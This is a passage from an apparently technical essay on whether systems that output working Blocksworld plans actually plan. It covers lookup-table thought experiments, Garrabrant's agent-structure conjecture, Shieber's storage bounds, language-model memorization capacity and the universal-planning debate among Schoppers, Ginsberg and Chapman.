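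A very small planner shows how far this can go. It controls two blocks, A and B, which start side by side on the table. A user can make three requests: "apart", "A on B" or "B on A". The planner remembers where the blocks are. If the request is not already met, it tries every sequence of one move and then every sequence of two, prints the first sequence that reaches the goal, and updates its memory. The session ends after two requests. Unrolling takes four steps:

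1. **Branch on the input.** The user can type only three things, so replace the instruction to read a request with three branches, one for each.
2. **Run the search early.** In the branch for "A on B", the starting arrangement and the goal are both fixed, so the search doesn't have to wait for a user. It finds the move of A onto B. Replace the search in that branch with an instruction to print this move.
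3. **Do the same for the second request.** Each branch now splits into three. If the user asks for "A on B" and then "B on A", the search starts with A on top of B. The only legal move is A to the table, which isn't enough. Two sequences of two moves begin that way: one puts A back on B, and the other puts B on A. Save the one that works.
4. **Delete what is left over.** No branch uses the search or the memory any more, so remove both.

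The finished program consists of twelve replies:

| First request | Reply | Then "apart" | Then "A on B" | Then "B on A" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "apart" | no move | no move | A onto B | B onto A |
| "A on B" | A onto B | A to table | no move | A to table, B onto A |
| "B on A" | B onto A | B to table | B to table, A onto B | no move |

A table for a session of ten requests would need 88,572 replies. A programmer who ignored the ban on registers could store the present arrangement in a register and use only nine replies, one for each combination of present arrangement and goal. That version would work for a session of any length.

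McDermott proves that the same method works on a program that models Aunt Bertha for an hour. The program is a loop that reads the judge's remark, reacts to it using a store of beliefs, updates the store and starts again. A one-hour countdown guarantees that the loop ends, and any random choices can be made in advance. The result is a huge list of instructions, each giving the reply to one series of remarks. The list has no store of beliefs, because its replies already reflect every effect the beliefs could have had.

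He then asks at what point the intelligent program stopped being intelligent. Its abilities never changed, and he finds no plausible point. He concludes that if the model had mental states, the table has them too.

### What unrolling keeps

The proof guarantees that the lookup table gives the same replies as the planner, but the lookup table only stores the plans and does no planning. When a user asks for "A on B" and then "B on A", the planner represents the arrangement with both blocks on the table, evaluates putting A back, rejects that and moves B. The lookup table, which doesn't contain the rejected sequence, matches the two requests against stored ones and prints the reply.

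McDermott's question about when the change happens has a definite answer for planning. The program stops planning one branch at a time, as someone runs each branch's search in advance and stores the result. Halfway through the process above, the program looks up its reply to the first request but still plans its reply to the second.

His argument works better for beliefs than for planning. Perhaps Aunt Bertha's belief that her husband is called Herb consists largely of her readiness to say "Herb" when somebody asks, and the table would print the same answer. But planning is a process that takes place at a particular time. McDermott stores a delay with every character of every reply, so the table pauses over a long division as a person would, but it does none of the calculation that a person does during the pause.

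In the two-block example, the fixed rule for Blocksworld, which puts misplaced blocks on the table and then builds the goal stacks, gives the same twelve replies as the search, so unrolling either program produces the same table. If a table kept the planning of the program it came from, this one would have to plan because the search produces it and also not plan because the rule produces it.

McDermott's construction also seems to break his own rule against acting out the conversations. He calls the transformations "perfectly mindless", unlike a swarm of actors, but filling in a reply means running the model's reaction to one particular conversation, just as step 2 means running the search. The unrolled table is therefore a recording of the model, as the earlier table was of the actors. If the model of Aunt Bertha has mental states whenever it runs, it has them an astronomical number of times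 during the table's construction. Yudkowsky noticed this in *GAZP vs. GLUT*, writing that computing such a table from a human brain would create "uncounted googols of human beings".

The philosophers David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson compare the lookup machine to a person who can find square roots only by consulting a table, and who therefore doesn't fully understand what a square root is. McDermott makes the good objection that they have picked one part of the machine, imagined a person doing its job, and attributed that person's ignorance to the whole machine. This objection doesn't affect the case against planning in the unrolled program, which depends only on what happens between the request and the reply.

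He also points out that any program with a limited running time passes through a finite number of states, so a large enough tree diagram can describe everything it might do. This is equally true of a program that searches. A number with fewer than 60,000 binary digits can label any one of 10^17,500 states, and those digits could encode structured beliefs or the changing weights of a neural network. So even if someone could write out a language model's behaviour as a table, the model might not work by looking things up.

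### The same table by accident

The tape of Block's accidental machine came into being without programmers, so the machine has no history of planning. McDermott argues that if one table can appear by chance, so can one that settles every mathematical conjecture of interest to humans, or one that composes symphonies in the style of Mozart. Almost all accidental tables would print gibberish, and he thinks most would have no psychological states. But he asks how anyone could rule out that a table that passed the Turing test was a "hyperoptimized version of a respectable mental model".

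Suppose someone draws slips of paper from a hat and happens to get the twelve replies in the right order. We could equally well describe the result as an unrolled search program or an unrolled fixed rule. It came from neither, so nothing in its history favours one description over the other. Block treats the accidental table and the carefully made one alike because they do the same thing after each request, and he concludes that neither plans.

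Yudkowsky agrees with Block about a table that arises by pure chance, though Yudkowsky is writing about consciousness, not planning. He compares a table computed from a human brain to a mobile phone, which can produce a speech about consciousness because somebody at the other end is conscious. If a philosopher replies that the table came from a random process, Yudkowsky asks how anyone found it among all the useless ones. He argues that a procedure that reliably picked out a humanlike table would itself probably be conscious, and that a philosopher who stipulates a lucky draw has picked the table themselves. The only exception is a table that really does arise by accident, which Yudkowsky thinks wouldn't be conscious, since there must be "more to it than inputs and outputs".

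### Garrabrant's conjecture

In August 2019 Scott Garrabrant, a researcher on the theory of agents, raised a similar idea on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, by asking whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. Under one possible definition, a system has agent-like architecture if it has a world model and a goal, and searches its possible outputs for one that the model predicts will lead to the goal. This is close to how this report defines planning.

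A giant lookup table looks like an obvious counterexample, because it could behave like an agent without any search inside. Garrabrant replies that it isn't a direct one, since perhaps the only way to obtain such a table is to use an agent-like system to find it. A program that prints all possible tables doesn't help either, because something still has to point to the good one. His fuller conjecture is that when a program behaves like an agent, there must be agent-like architecture in at least one of three places:

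- the program itself
- the program's causal history
- the process that brought the program to someone's attention

The unrolled planner fits the conjecture because a search produced its table. Even Block's accidental machine fits in a sense, because Block chose it from all the machines he could have imagined.

Garrabrant was not confident that anyone could make the conjecture precise and keep it interesting. Defining agent-like behaviour as whatever only an agent-like architecture can produce would make the conjecture true but uninformative. A reader asked about the *Sphex* wasp, which repeats the same routine in response to the same stimulus. The wasp may not be an agent, or it may be part of a larger one whose search took place among the wasp's ancestors. Garrabrant answered that he wanted his definition to be general enough to include evolution, though evolution alone might not produce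 behaviour much more agent-like than the wasp's.

The conjecture can easily become trivial. The reader who brought up the wasp observed that if a "world model" can be anything that carries information about the world, and "search" any process that yields information about outcomes, then the conjecture is practically guaranteed to be true, because reliably getting a particular result requires information about that result. Another reader said that to bring about a chosen result more often than chance would, a system needs information about its surroundings and the effects of its actions, a way to use both in choosing, and a tendency to carry out the choice. Bacteria meet these conditions, with much of the information built in by evolution. The same reader thought the conjecture was almost a tautology and doubted that "architecture" was the right word for ingredients that can arise as side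 effects.

The conjecture that agent-like behaviour *probably* comes with agent-like structure remains unproved. *Agent structure problem* calls it a "pre-formal conjecture", and Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, reports on a project that was too short to find and prove a theorem.

Even a proof of the three-part version of the conjecture wouldn't show that a system that writes a working plan also planned it, because the conjecture allows the planning to have happened somewhere else. For example, a person who asks a language model for a hundred plans and publishes the one that works has done part of the choosing.

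### Plans from the training text

A language model has planners in its causal history, because people wrote most of its training text. In 2008, Yudkowsky imagined a similar case, a chatbot that remixes what people have written about consciousness, and said that the people who wrote the original text are conscious. In the same way, when a language model prints a working plan, the people who wrote its training text may have done the planning.

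An author's earlier work can completely explain a model's plan if the author faced the same problem. Textbooks have printed Sussman's anomaly and its solution for decades, so a model that gives the three moves may only be repeating them, like the machine that plays back the actors' recordings. The textbook's author may also have copied the solution, but somebody found it first, perhaps by comparing possible moves or by pushing blocks around until the stack was right.

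The explanation fails if no author faced the problem. This can't happen with Block's machine, because its tape answers everything a judge could type. Commenting on LessWrong as NedBlock (2010), Block explained that his programmers don't have to think of every theory a judge might bring up. They respond to every string a judge could type, and some of those strings happen to describe lasers. The people who wrote a language model's training text answered only the problems that interested them. For example, none of them had worked out plans for the Blocksworld problems of up to 477 blocks that researchers generated for a 2025 test.

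The authors could still have supplied a method, such as the fixed rule for Blocksworld. If so, they did the clever part, but the model still had to work out the particular moves.

A model could also assemble a plan from parts that different authors wrote. *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026), a draft note, proposes that a language model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contains "sufficiently similar tasks". It allows for rare tasks that break down into common ones, such as giving the product of 132 and 832 together with the capital of Bolivia. The note predicts that a typical model will be much better at chess than at "chmess", a version of chess with altered rules, and that this gap will be wider than a typical person's. That prediction is testable, but the main claim is hard to test until someone specifies how similar the tasks must be.

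Assembly explains the answer about Bolivia because its two halves don't affect each other, but the two halves of the goal in Sussman's anomaly, A on B and B on C, do. Putting B on C first buries A, and putting A on B first means A has to come off again before B can move. The correct plan clears A so that it can go on B, but puts B on C before moving A. Two authors who had each solved one half would not have supplied this order, so if the whole plan isn't in the training text, something else has to account for the order.

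The training process might account for it. *LLMs as Giant Lookup-Tables of Shallow Circuits* (2026), a LessWrong post that cites Garrabrant's remark about causal history, suggests that a language model is a huge collection of short computations that can feed into one another. It raises the possibility that training did all the optimizing and the finished model mostly selects from the results. This would be amortized planning, like training a chess network on the moves of a search program. The table's entries would be small procedures instead of finished answers, so the model could solve problems that no author had faced.

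As evidence, the post offers the impression that models tend to try one strategy after another and less often use the details of a failure to form a complicated new one. One reader replied that people also rely mostly on shallow rules of thumb, and that language models working as agents carry out general searches. Others pointed out that a forward pass can use internal states from earlier passes as well as the printed tokens, which gives the model more working memory than the post assumed. The post concedes that long reasoning traces might chain together enough of these short computations to make its account irrelevant.

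## How many correct answers rule out a lookup table

A lookup table has to store every answer it gives. Suppose a *black box* takes questions and prints answers, and we can't look inside it but know how many bits it can store. If it can answer more questions than a table of that size could hold answers for, it isn't a lookup table. Nobody has time to ask trillions of questions, though, so we need a way to infer from the few answers a tester sees how many the box could have given.

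### From a sample of answers to a general capacity

Shieber, a computer scientist at Harvard, supplies this step in his defence of the Turing test. He starts from the amended definition in Block's paper, which requires an intelligent system to avert an exponential explosion of search. In Block's machine it is storage that explodes, so Shieber states the condition in terms of storage. According to his *compact conception*, an agent is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to any series of remarks without storage that grows exponentially with the length of the series. Shieber thinks, contrary to Block, that a conversation can test for such a condition on a machine's insides, if we accept a tiny chance of error and a weak assumption about physics.

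His model is the *interactive proof*, a procedure from theoretical computer science in which a verifier becomes convinced that a claim is true by asking random questions. Suppose someone claims that two large diagrams of dots and lines are connected differently. The verifier secretly picks one diagram, shuffles its dots and asks which diagram it was. If the diagrams differ, a claimant with enough computing power can always tell. If they are the same, the claimant can only guess, with a 1 in 2^*k* chance of being right *k* times in a row.

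Shieber tests for a general capacity in a similar way. He counts a box as having the capacity if it can answer at least half of all possible questions, and he passes it if it answers at least 75% of *k* random ones. He compares this to throwing darts at random at a board that stands for all possible questions, with a red region for those the box can answer. If 75 of 100 darts land in the red region, it almost certainly covers more than half the board.

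A box without the capacity gets at least *k*/2 of the sample wrong on average, but to pass, it must get no more than *k*/4 wrong. By the Chernoff bound, the chance that a random count with average μ falls below that average by a fraction δ or more is at most e^(−μδ²/2). Here μ is *k*/2 and δ is 1/2, so the box's chance of passing is at most e^(−*k*/16).

| Random questions (*k*) | Upper limit on the chance that a box without the capacity passes |
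|---|---|
| 100 | about 1 in 500 |
| 300 | about 1 in 10^8 |
| 1,000 | about 1 in 10^27 |

Shieber puts the chance of a false pass on 300 questions at 1 in 10^10, and adds that if all of humanity took the test, we should expect no false passes. His formula allows up to about 60 among eight billion people. This error doesn't matter, because the formula gives an upper bound far above the true chance. For a box that can answer exactly half of all questions, the true chance of getting 75 or more out of 100 is about 1 in 3.5 million.

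The tester draws 100 questions at random after the table's makers have finished, so the makers can't store just those 100 answers. A table that covers less than about half of all possible questions will almost certainly fail. The number of possible questions grows exponentially with their length, and so does the size of a table that covers half of them.

### The longest conversation a table could survive

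A lookup table for conversations longer than about 140 words would be too big to fit in the universe. Shieber allowed one bit of storage for every cube with sides of about one Planck length, which gives about 10^184 bits for the whole universe, and he rounded this up to 10^200. A table of that size can cover conversations of up to about 670 bits, since 2^670 is roughly 10^200. Written English carries only about one bit per character, because most letters are easy to predict from the ones before, so 670 bits is about 670 characters or 140 words, which take less than a minute to say. If the universe could hold 10^1200 bits, the limit would still be only about 800 words.

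Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, repeated the calculation with better figures and got 36.6 seconds. He then took into account that distant storage is useless if its answer arrives after the test ends. In a test of 37 seconds, only storage within 37 light-seconds can contribute. A store of that radius supports a test of only about 27 seconds, which shrinks the useful radius again, and the limit settles at 27.1 seconds regardless of the size and age of the universe.

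Physicists who work on quantum gravity have proposed a stricter limit, in which the most information a region can hold depends on its surface area instead of its volume. That limit reduces the longest test a lookup table could pass to 18 seconds. It applies however finely matter can be divided, so it also counts against Block's suggestion that his tape might fit inside a head if matter were infinitely divisible. At a more realistic density of a terabit per cubic centimetre, a machine with a radius of one mile could pass a test of only 5.6 seconds, or about 19 words.

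Shieber concludes that the memorizing machine is no objection to the Turing test. He is right if the test is meant to provide evidence in our universe. Block's claim was about what is logically possible. Shieber grants that claim, and in the earlier paper he also allows that some other argument might show the test to be insufficient.

Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, uses the giant table against a different claim, that no computer could ever pass the Turing test. He assumes that two people never exchange more than 10^20 bits before one decides that the other is conscious. The number of possible exchanges is then finite, so a finite table could list the right response at every point, and a computer could in principle run it. Someone who still doubts that computers can pass therefore has to argue that any program that passes needs time, memory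 or program length that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, and so does little better than the table. Aaronson sees no compelling evidence for this and little hope of a proof. Mathematicians can't yet prove even the better-defined conjecture that P ≠ NP, which implies that some puzzles are much harder to solve than to check.

All these figures are for tables that handle unrestricted conversation. A table that only has to answer planning problems can be far smaller. For three blocks, it needs only 169 plans. To apply the argument to plans, we need to know how much space a table takes and how many problems there are.

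### The smallest possible table

In *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, a LessWrong post, Harwood (2025) calculates how much space a lookup table needs. He counts a program as a lookup table if it stores a representation of each input and its output, and answers by searching for the matching input. In the table, a short codeword can stand for a string a billion characters long, provided another part of the program translates between them.

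The codewords can't all be short, because the program has to tell them apart when they are written one after another without gaps. In any code that allows this, the codeword lengths *l*₁, *l*₂ and so on satisfy the Kraft–McMillan inequality, which means that the sum of the terms 2^(−*l*ᵢ) is at most 1. A one-bit codeword uses up half of that limit, and a ten-bit codeword uses about a thousandth.

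Suppose the table has *m* cells, counting inputs and outputs together, and string *i* appears in *n*ᵢ of them. The aim is to make the total length as small as possible within the budget:

```
total length:        L = Σ nᵢ lᵢ
budget, all spent:   Σ 2^(−lᵢ) = 1
at the minimum:      nᵢ = c · 2^(−lᵢ), with the same c for every string
sum over i:          m = c
so:                  lᵢ = log₂(m / nᵢ)
and:                 L = Σ nᵢ log₂(m / nᵢ)
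```

The third line comes from the method of Lagrange multipliers, a standard way to minimize a quantity under a constraint. In the result, strings that occur more often get shorter codewords. If all the strings are different, every *n*ᵢ is 1 and *m* equals the number of distinct strings, *N*. The table then needs at least *N* log₂ *N* bits, plus room for the programs that search and translate. *N* counts both inputs and outputs, so this table holds *N*/2 question-answer pairs.

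In Harwood's example, a box contains a million-bit program and seems to add a thousand zeros to the end of any string. *N* log₂ *N* reaches a million when *N* is about 63,000. If the box gives the right output for about 31,500 different inputs, it can't be using a table. With Harwood's method, the tester must check every one of those inputs. Combining it with Shieber's random sampling greatly reduces the number of questions.

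### Ten blocks and a trillion parameters

Ten blocks can be arranged in stacks in 58,941,091 ways. A line of ten blocks has 10! orders, and choosing *k* − 1 of its nine gaps cuts it into *k* stacks. The number of arrangements with *k* stacks is therefore 10! times the number of ways to choose the gaps, divided by *k*! because the order of the stacks doesn't matter. Summing over *k* from 1 to 10 gives the total. (For three blocks, this method gives 6 + 6 + 1 = 13.) Any arrangement can be the start and any can be the goal, so there are 58,941,091², or about 3.5 × 10^15, different problems.

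A network with 10^12 *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts, holds 1.6 × 10^13 bits if each parameter takes 16 bits. *N* log₂ *N* reaches that figure when *N* is about 4.1 × 10^11, so a table in this network could hold at most about 2 × 10^11 problems with their plans. That covers about one ten-block problem in 17,000, even if the network stores nothing else.

Suppose a tester draws ten of these problems at random and the network solves them all. The chance that a table would contain all ten is about 1 in 2 × 10^42. The chance that it would contain at least seven is about 1 in 3 × 10^27, so the network doesn't need a perfect score. If the tester draws only two problems, the chance that the table contains both is about 1 in 280 million.

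A few questions are enough because a table that fits in the network could cover only a small share of the problems. Shieber's thresholds lead to the same conclusion. A table covering half of all ten-block problems would need about 1.8 × 10^17 bits, roughly 11,000 times as many as the network has.

### How much a network can actually memorize

A network probably can't use all 16 bits of each parameter for storage. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how many it can use. They trained small language models on random sequences of tokens, which contain no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them only by memorizing them. They then calculated how many fewer bits were needed to describe the training data with the help of each model. As they added data, this number rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the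 precision of the parameters from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

*Physics of Language Models* (2024) gives a lower figure, 2 bits per parameter, for factual knowledge such as the capital of a country. With either figure, the table in the example shrinks:

| Bits stored per parameter | Problems that fit | Share of all ten-block problems | Chance of containing ten random ones |
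|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (every bit) | 2 × 10^11 | 1 in 17,000 | 1 in 2 × 10^42 |
| 3.6 (Morris and colleagues) | 5 × 10^10 | 1 in 70,000 | 1 in 3 × 10^48 |
| 2 (*Physics of Language Models*) | 3 × 10^10 | 1 in 124,000 | 1 in 9 × 10^50 |

The measured figures are less certain than the row for 16 bits. Morris and colleagues measured models with at most 20 million parameters, so applying their result to a trillion parameters extrapolates it by a factor of 50,000. They also describe it as a lower bound, since training may not find the best way to store the data. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier experiments understated capacity because they used too little training and tuning. They trained small networks on up to 49,920 random facts and found that the width a network needed grew only with the logarithm of the number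 of facts, not counting the network's list of numbers for each word, which grew along with the data. But a trillion 16-bit parameters cannot store more than 1.6 × 10^13 bits of information, however well they are trained, so the first row of the table holds whichever measurement is right.

The example also assumes that we know the size of the network, and companies don't publish the sizes of their closed models. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, estimates them by reversing the storage argument. A model that can recall a given number of obscure facts must have room for them, so its score on 1,400 factual questions roughly indicates its size. Li calibrated the method on 93 models of known size, the largest with 1,600 billion parameters, and the estimates are accurate to within a factor of about three. That is close enough here, because a table filling a network of three trillion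 16-bit parameters would still cover only one ten-block problem in about 5,800. It matters much more whether the model can search the web or run a planning program while it answers, because if it can, the box includes whatever the model can reach.

A network too small to hold a lookup table can't be using one, but a network with enough room may not be using one either. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained small networks on division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. They trained on half of all the problems and tested on the other half. When the answers were random, their networks could store about 0.785 bits per parameter. For several versions of the task, the smallest networks that got nearly everything right were slightly too small, by this measure, to have stored the training answers, so they must have learned something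 more compact than the table.

Somewhat larger networks could store all the training answers, yet they did well on the unseen half as soon as they did well on the training half. Song and Ye suggest that this depends on whether a network memorizes faster than it learns to divide. At that size, the networks took longer to memorize random answers than to learn division. Larger networks memorize faster, and many of them memorized the training answers first and learned to divide later.

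### Which problems the tester picks

The calculation for ten blocks assumes that the tester draws problems at random from all 3.5 × 10^15. A table that covers one problem in 17,000 could get a perfect score if those were the problems people usually ask. Shieber describes a similar failure, the "cooked demo", in which the questioner keeps to topics that the program's makers prepared. The transcript looks impressive to anyone who doesn't know how the questions were chosen.

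The space of problems also has to be large. The Blocksworld problems in *PlanBench* have at most five blocks. Five blocks can be arranged in 501 ways, which gives 251,001 pairs of start and goal. A table with a plan for every pair would take up a negligible part of a large network, so even a perfect score on problems of that size can't rule out a table by this argument. Corrêa and colleagues generated new problems with up to 477 blocks, which are a much better test.

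### Tables with some calculation in front

Harwood's formula counts the space for the inputs, but a program may not need to store them. Readers of his post pointed out that it could calculate from each input where the answer is stored. Repeated outputs also save space, so *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* recommends choosing a set of test questions that together should have many different answers.

Blocksworld is well suited to ruling out a lookup table. A plan carried out from a given start can end in only one arrangement, so each of the 58,941,091 possible goals needs its own plan. If a table stores only plans and fills them in one start at a time, each plan still takes about 26 bits on average. Such a table covers about one problem in 5,600 if it uses all 16 bits of every parameter, so ten correct answers easily rule it out.

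Renaming the blocks shrinks the table far more. Swapping the names of two blocks throughout a problem changes only the labels, and ten blocks can swap names in 3,628,800 ways. A program could rename the blocks in a standard way, look up the plan and then change the names back. It would need only about a billion entries. At 200 bits each, which is enough to write out the problem and its plan, the entries would take up 2 × 10^11 bits, about 5% of what a trillion-parameter network could store at 3.6 bits per parameter. This program would solve every ten-block problem, so no number of correct answers at that size would rule it out.

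Larger problems would rule out a lookup table that relies only on renaming the blocks. With 15 blocks, there are about 3 × 10^15 problems even after renaming, nearly as many as there are with ten blocks before renaming. A designer could have the program do more before the lookup, such as splitting a problem into independent parts to look up separately. With each such step, the program relies less on the table and becomes more like a general method.

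Harwood distinguishes a lookup table from a calculation by whether the program has a separate entry for each input. He imagines a program that takes the last digit of a number and looks up its square in a table of ten entries. It works for every whole number, and he counts it as actually computing the function. By that standard, the program that renames blocks is partly a table and partly a calculation. One reader replied that almost all real programs are such mixtures, and that it is nearly always more important to know which algorithm a program uses than whether it is a table.

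### Passing the test without planning

The fixed rule for Blocksworld passes every version of this test without comparing possible futures. Ten correct answers to random ten-block problems therefore justify concluding that a system is not a pure lookup table, but not that it is a planner. Harwood describes his result as a very weak *selection theorem*. Selection theorems draw conclusions about a system's structure from its behaviour, and this one rules out only the pure table.

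The rule is also a counterexample to a version of Shieber's compact conception that replaces intelligence with planning, because the rule produces working plans without exponential storage but doesn't plan.

Aaronson reports a more ambitious argument that critics made in reply to the philosopher John Searle. They said that if a compact, efficient program passed the Turing test, we could explain its success only by supposing that it represented abstract concepts and could learn and reason. Aaronson finds this interesting but is reluctant to conclude that a program's compactness could make it sentient. The critics may be right about unrestricted conversation, since nobody knows a short rule for it. But to explain success at Blocksworld, we need only suppose that a program keeps a record of where each block is and can tell which blocks are misplaced.

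A tester could ask for the shortest plan instead of any plan that works. Finding the shortest plan is NP-hard, so no known short rule finds it quickly in every case. Solving large random problems with many deadlocks would therefore be better evidence of search than solving ordinary ones, although a rule that usually makes good choices could still do well.

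## Universal plans and the compact rules that replaced them

Block's machine was a thought experiment, but in the late 1980s researchers seriously debated storing an action for every situation a robot might meet. The computer scientist Marcel Schoppers proposed a version of this, and Matthew Ginsberg of Stanford University replied that such a store would be impossibly large. David Chapman, a graduate student at MIT, then solved Ginsberg's test problem with a system that neither stored the answers nor planned.

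### A robot, three blocks and a baby

A conventional planning program receives a start and a goal and returns a sequence of actions. If something unexpected happens halfway through, the rest of the sequence may be useless. Schoppers (1987), in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, gave the planner only the goal. The plan then can't depend on one course of events, so it has to include a reaction to each anticipated situation. He called this a *universal plan*.

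Schoppers's later patent, *Automated plan synthesizer and plan execution method*, describes a test problem in which a robot arm has to build a tower of blocks, A on B on C, on a table it shares with a mischievous baby. The baby flattens towers, snatches blocks out of the gripper and throws blocks at the robot. The robot may not touch the baby or snatch anything back.

Three blocks can stand in 13 arrangements, leaving aside any block in the gripper. A universal plan for this one goal therefore needs 13 entries, each with a single action, and they reduce to four lines:

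| Arrangement | Action | Entries covered |
|---|---|---|
| A on B on C | Stop | 1 |
| B on C, with A beside them | A onto B | 1 |
| B and C both clear, with C on the table | B onto C | 2 |
| Anything else | Top block of the stack to the table | 9 |

In Sussman's anomaly, where C stands on A with B beside them, the last line applies first, so the robot moves C to the table. It then moves B onto C. Suppose the baby knocks B back onto the table while the robot is reaching for A. If the robot were following a fixed sequence, it would put A on B anyway, and the tower would lack its bottom block. With the universal plan, it checks the arrangement again, finds that the third line applies, and puts B back on C.

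Schoppers's planner uses a description of what each arm movement does to build a tree backwards from the goal, rather than listing arrangements. To get A onto B, the arm's last action is to lower A, and three conditions must hold first: B is clear, the gripper holds A, and the gripper is over B. Under each condition, the tree gives an action that would bring it about and the conditions for that action. The planner also generates ordering rules. For example, B must go onto C before A goes onto B, because the gripper can't lift B with A on top of it. Any planning happens before the robot starts. While the robot works, it follows the tree down to an action whose conditions already hold, carries out that action and checks again.

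### Ginsberg's count

Ginsberg subtitled his article *Universal Planning* "An (Almost) Universally Bad Idea". He defined a universal plan as any function from situations to actions that a robot can carry out immediately, so "stop and think" doesn't count as an action. He then asked how large an electronic circuit would have to be to hold such a plan.

Suppose the robot has *n* on-off sensors and every combination of readings is possible, so there are 2^*n* situations. It also has *a* on-off actuators, so it can respond to each situation in 2^*a* ways. The circuit has *g* gates, each with two inputs and one output, and there are 16 possible kinds of such gates.

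```
possible universal plans:          (2^a)^(2^n)
circuits with g gates, at most:    16^g · (g + n)^(2g + a)
```

The second line multiplies the choices of gate by the ways to wire them, since each of the 2*g* gate inputs and *a* actuators can take its signal from any gate or sensor. Each circuit carries out one plan, so most plans have no circuit until there are about as many circuits as plans. For a robot with one actuator, which only has to decide whether to act, that takes about 31,000 gates with 20 sensors and about 15 billion with 40. Ginsberg concluded that the number of gates generally grows exponentially with the number of sensors. Making the robot's movements less precise doesn't help, because even deciding whether to act takes this many gates.

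The storage limit in the previous section applied only to tables, while this count also covers circuits that calculate their answers. But that makes it a poor argument for planning, because a computer running a planning program is also a collection of gates, as Ginsberg himself pointed out. Letting a small program run for longer doesn't help either. There are at most 2^*k* programs of *k* bits, so a typical function from situations to actions has no short program, whether or not the program plans.

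Ginsberg answered that people seem able to solve planning problems by "figuring out what to do", and that a machine might copy their methods. He added that this depends on a predictable environment. He may well be right, but a predictable environment can also make a simple rule work.

As a challenge, Ginsberg proposed stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". He put the number of situations at more than 9!, or 362,880, and the formula used earlier for ten blocks gives 4,596,553 for nine. His Stanford colleague Nils Nilsson had already written a universal plan for the problem, but Nilsson assumed sensors that reported how much of the word was finished and which block to move first to uncover another. Ginsberg was not surprised that the plan worked with sensors like these. In the extreme case, a sensor could report "take action 1 now", and the robot would need no plan at all.

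### How Chapman's system stacks the blocks

In *Penguins Can Make Cake*, Chapman (1989) answered with Blockhead, a system that solves the fruitcake problem. It shares its name with Ned Block's machine by coincidence, since Chapman's system stacks blocks and his article doesn't mention Block. Unlike Block's machine, which has a stored reply for everything, Chapman's has no stored plans.

Chapman's system has a simulated visual system and a control circuit of 152 gates. The visual system tracks five *markers*, which are pointers to places in the image, and the circuit receives information only about those places. Its inputs indicate whether a marker is on a block, on the table or in empty space, which letter a marked block carries, and whether two markers are in the same place. The circuit can move a marker a set distance, jump it to the next object in some direction, put it where another marker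 is, or have the visual system place it on something with a given property, such as a block with the letter *e*. The circuit's only physical action is to put one marked thing on another.

Chapman made the task more general than Ginsberg's. His system copies whatever stack stands furthest to the right, using the other blocks. One marker stays on the table to show where unwanted blocks can go. The other four do the work:

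1. **Find the bottom of the model.** Put the model marker on any block. Move it down a block at a time until it reaches the table, then up one. Jump it to the right until there is nothing further right.
2. **Find the next block.** Read the letter at the model marker and put a second marker on a block with the same letter.
3. **Uncover that block.** Put a third marker on it, move the marker up until it is in empty space, then down one. If the second and third markers are in different places, something is on top of the wanted block. Move the block at the third marker to the table and repeat this step.
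4. **Put the block in place.** The last marker shows where it goes, which is the table for the first block and the top of the copy after that.
5. **Move up the model.** Raise the model marker by one block. If it is in empty space, the copy is complete. Otherwise go back to step 2.

Suppose the model is A on B on C, and the spare blocks are arranged as in Sussman's anomaly. The system looks for a C, finds it clear and puts it on the table. It then puts B on C and A on B. This is the shortest plan. The system never considers the tempting first move of B onto C, because it doesn't look for B until C is in place.

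Chapman showed the system solving a problem with 45 blocks, which he said have 45! configurations, or about 10^56. None of the system's steps depends on the number of blocks. He explained that the circuit could be small because most facts about the scene don't matter to the next action. Someone who wants a block from under a pile can ignore what is in the pile, because all of it goes on the table. A program that records the position of every block distinguishes a vast number of situations in which the right action is the same.

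The system doesn't plan in the sense used here, since it never represents the result of an action it hasn't taken. Chapman says it has no world model. It doesn't need one because it looks at the blocks again after each move. A language model that writes out a whole plan in advance can't look at the blocks between moves, but it could still choose each move with a rule like Chapman's.

### Whether the system meets the challenge

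Ginsberg's complaint about Nilsson's sensors could also apply here. The 152 gates don't include the visual system, and Chapman saved himself work by having the program read the blocks' positions directly from the simulation instead of from an image. But the visual system's output never specifies which block to move. The circuit determines that in step 3 by using the visual system several times. Apart from reading letters, the visual operations aren't specific to this task, and Chapman notes that colours could replace the letters.

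A more technical objection is that Chapman's system isn't a universal plan as Ginsberg defined it, because the markers give it a memory and it can respond differently to the same scene at different times. Chapman names this memory as one reason the counting argument doesn't apply. But Blocksworld doesn't require memory. The four-line table above has none, and the fixed rule from the first section also needs only the current arrangement and the goal.

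Chapman's other, more important reason is that Ginsberg's count is for an arbitrary function, and useful tasks are rarely arbitrary. Chapman wrote that Ginsberg's reasoning would also prove vision impossible, because the required computation would grow exponentially with the number of pixels.

Schoppers (1994), in *Estimating Reaction Plan Size*, later measured how much this matters in Blocksworld. He objected that Ginsberg had treated the sensors as independent, although sensors for "A is on B" and "B is on A", for example, can never both be on. If we count only the *w* situations that can occur, the average plan grows in proportion to *w*/log *w*, which is still far too fast. But Schoppers's actual universal plans for Blocksworld grew only with the cube of the number of blocks. Going from nine blocks to 18 multiplies the cube by eight and the number of arrangements by about 130 billion.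 He attributed the slower growth to variables, which let a single instruction for clearing "block X" serve for every block.

Ginsberg had concluded that an agent in an uncertain world always has to "look, to think, and only then to leap". Chapman's system looks and then acts, without thinking in between, in a task with far too many situations to store. This is a counterexample to the argument that a finite system facing open-ended inputs has to plan. Such a system can't store a separate answer for every input, but it may follow a few rules instead of planning.

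### What the three agreed on

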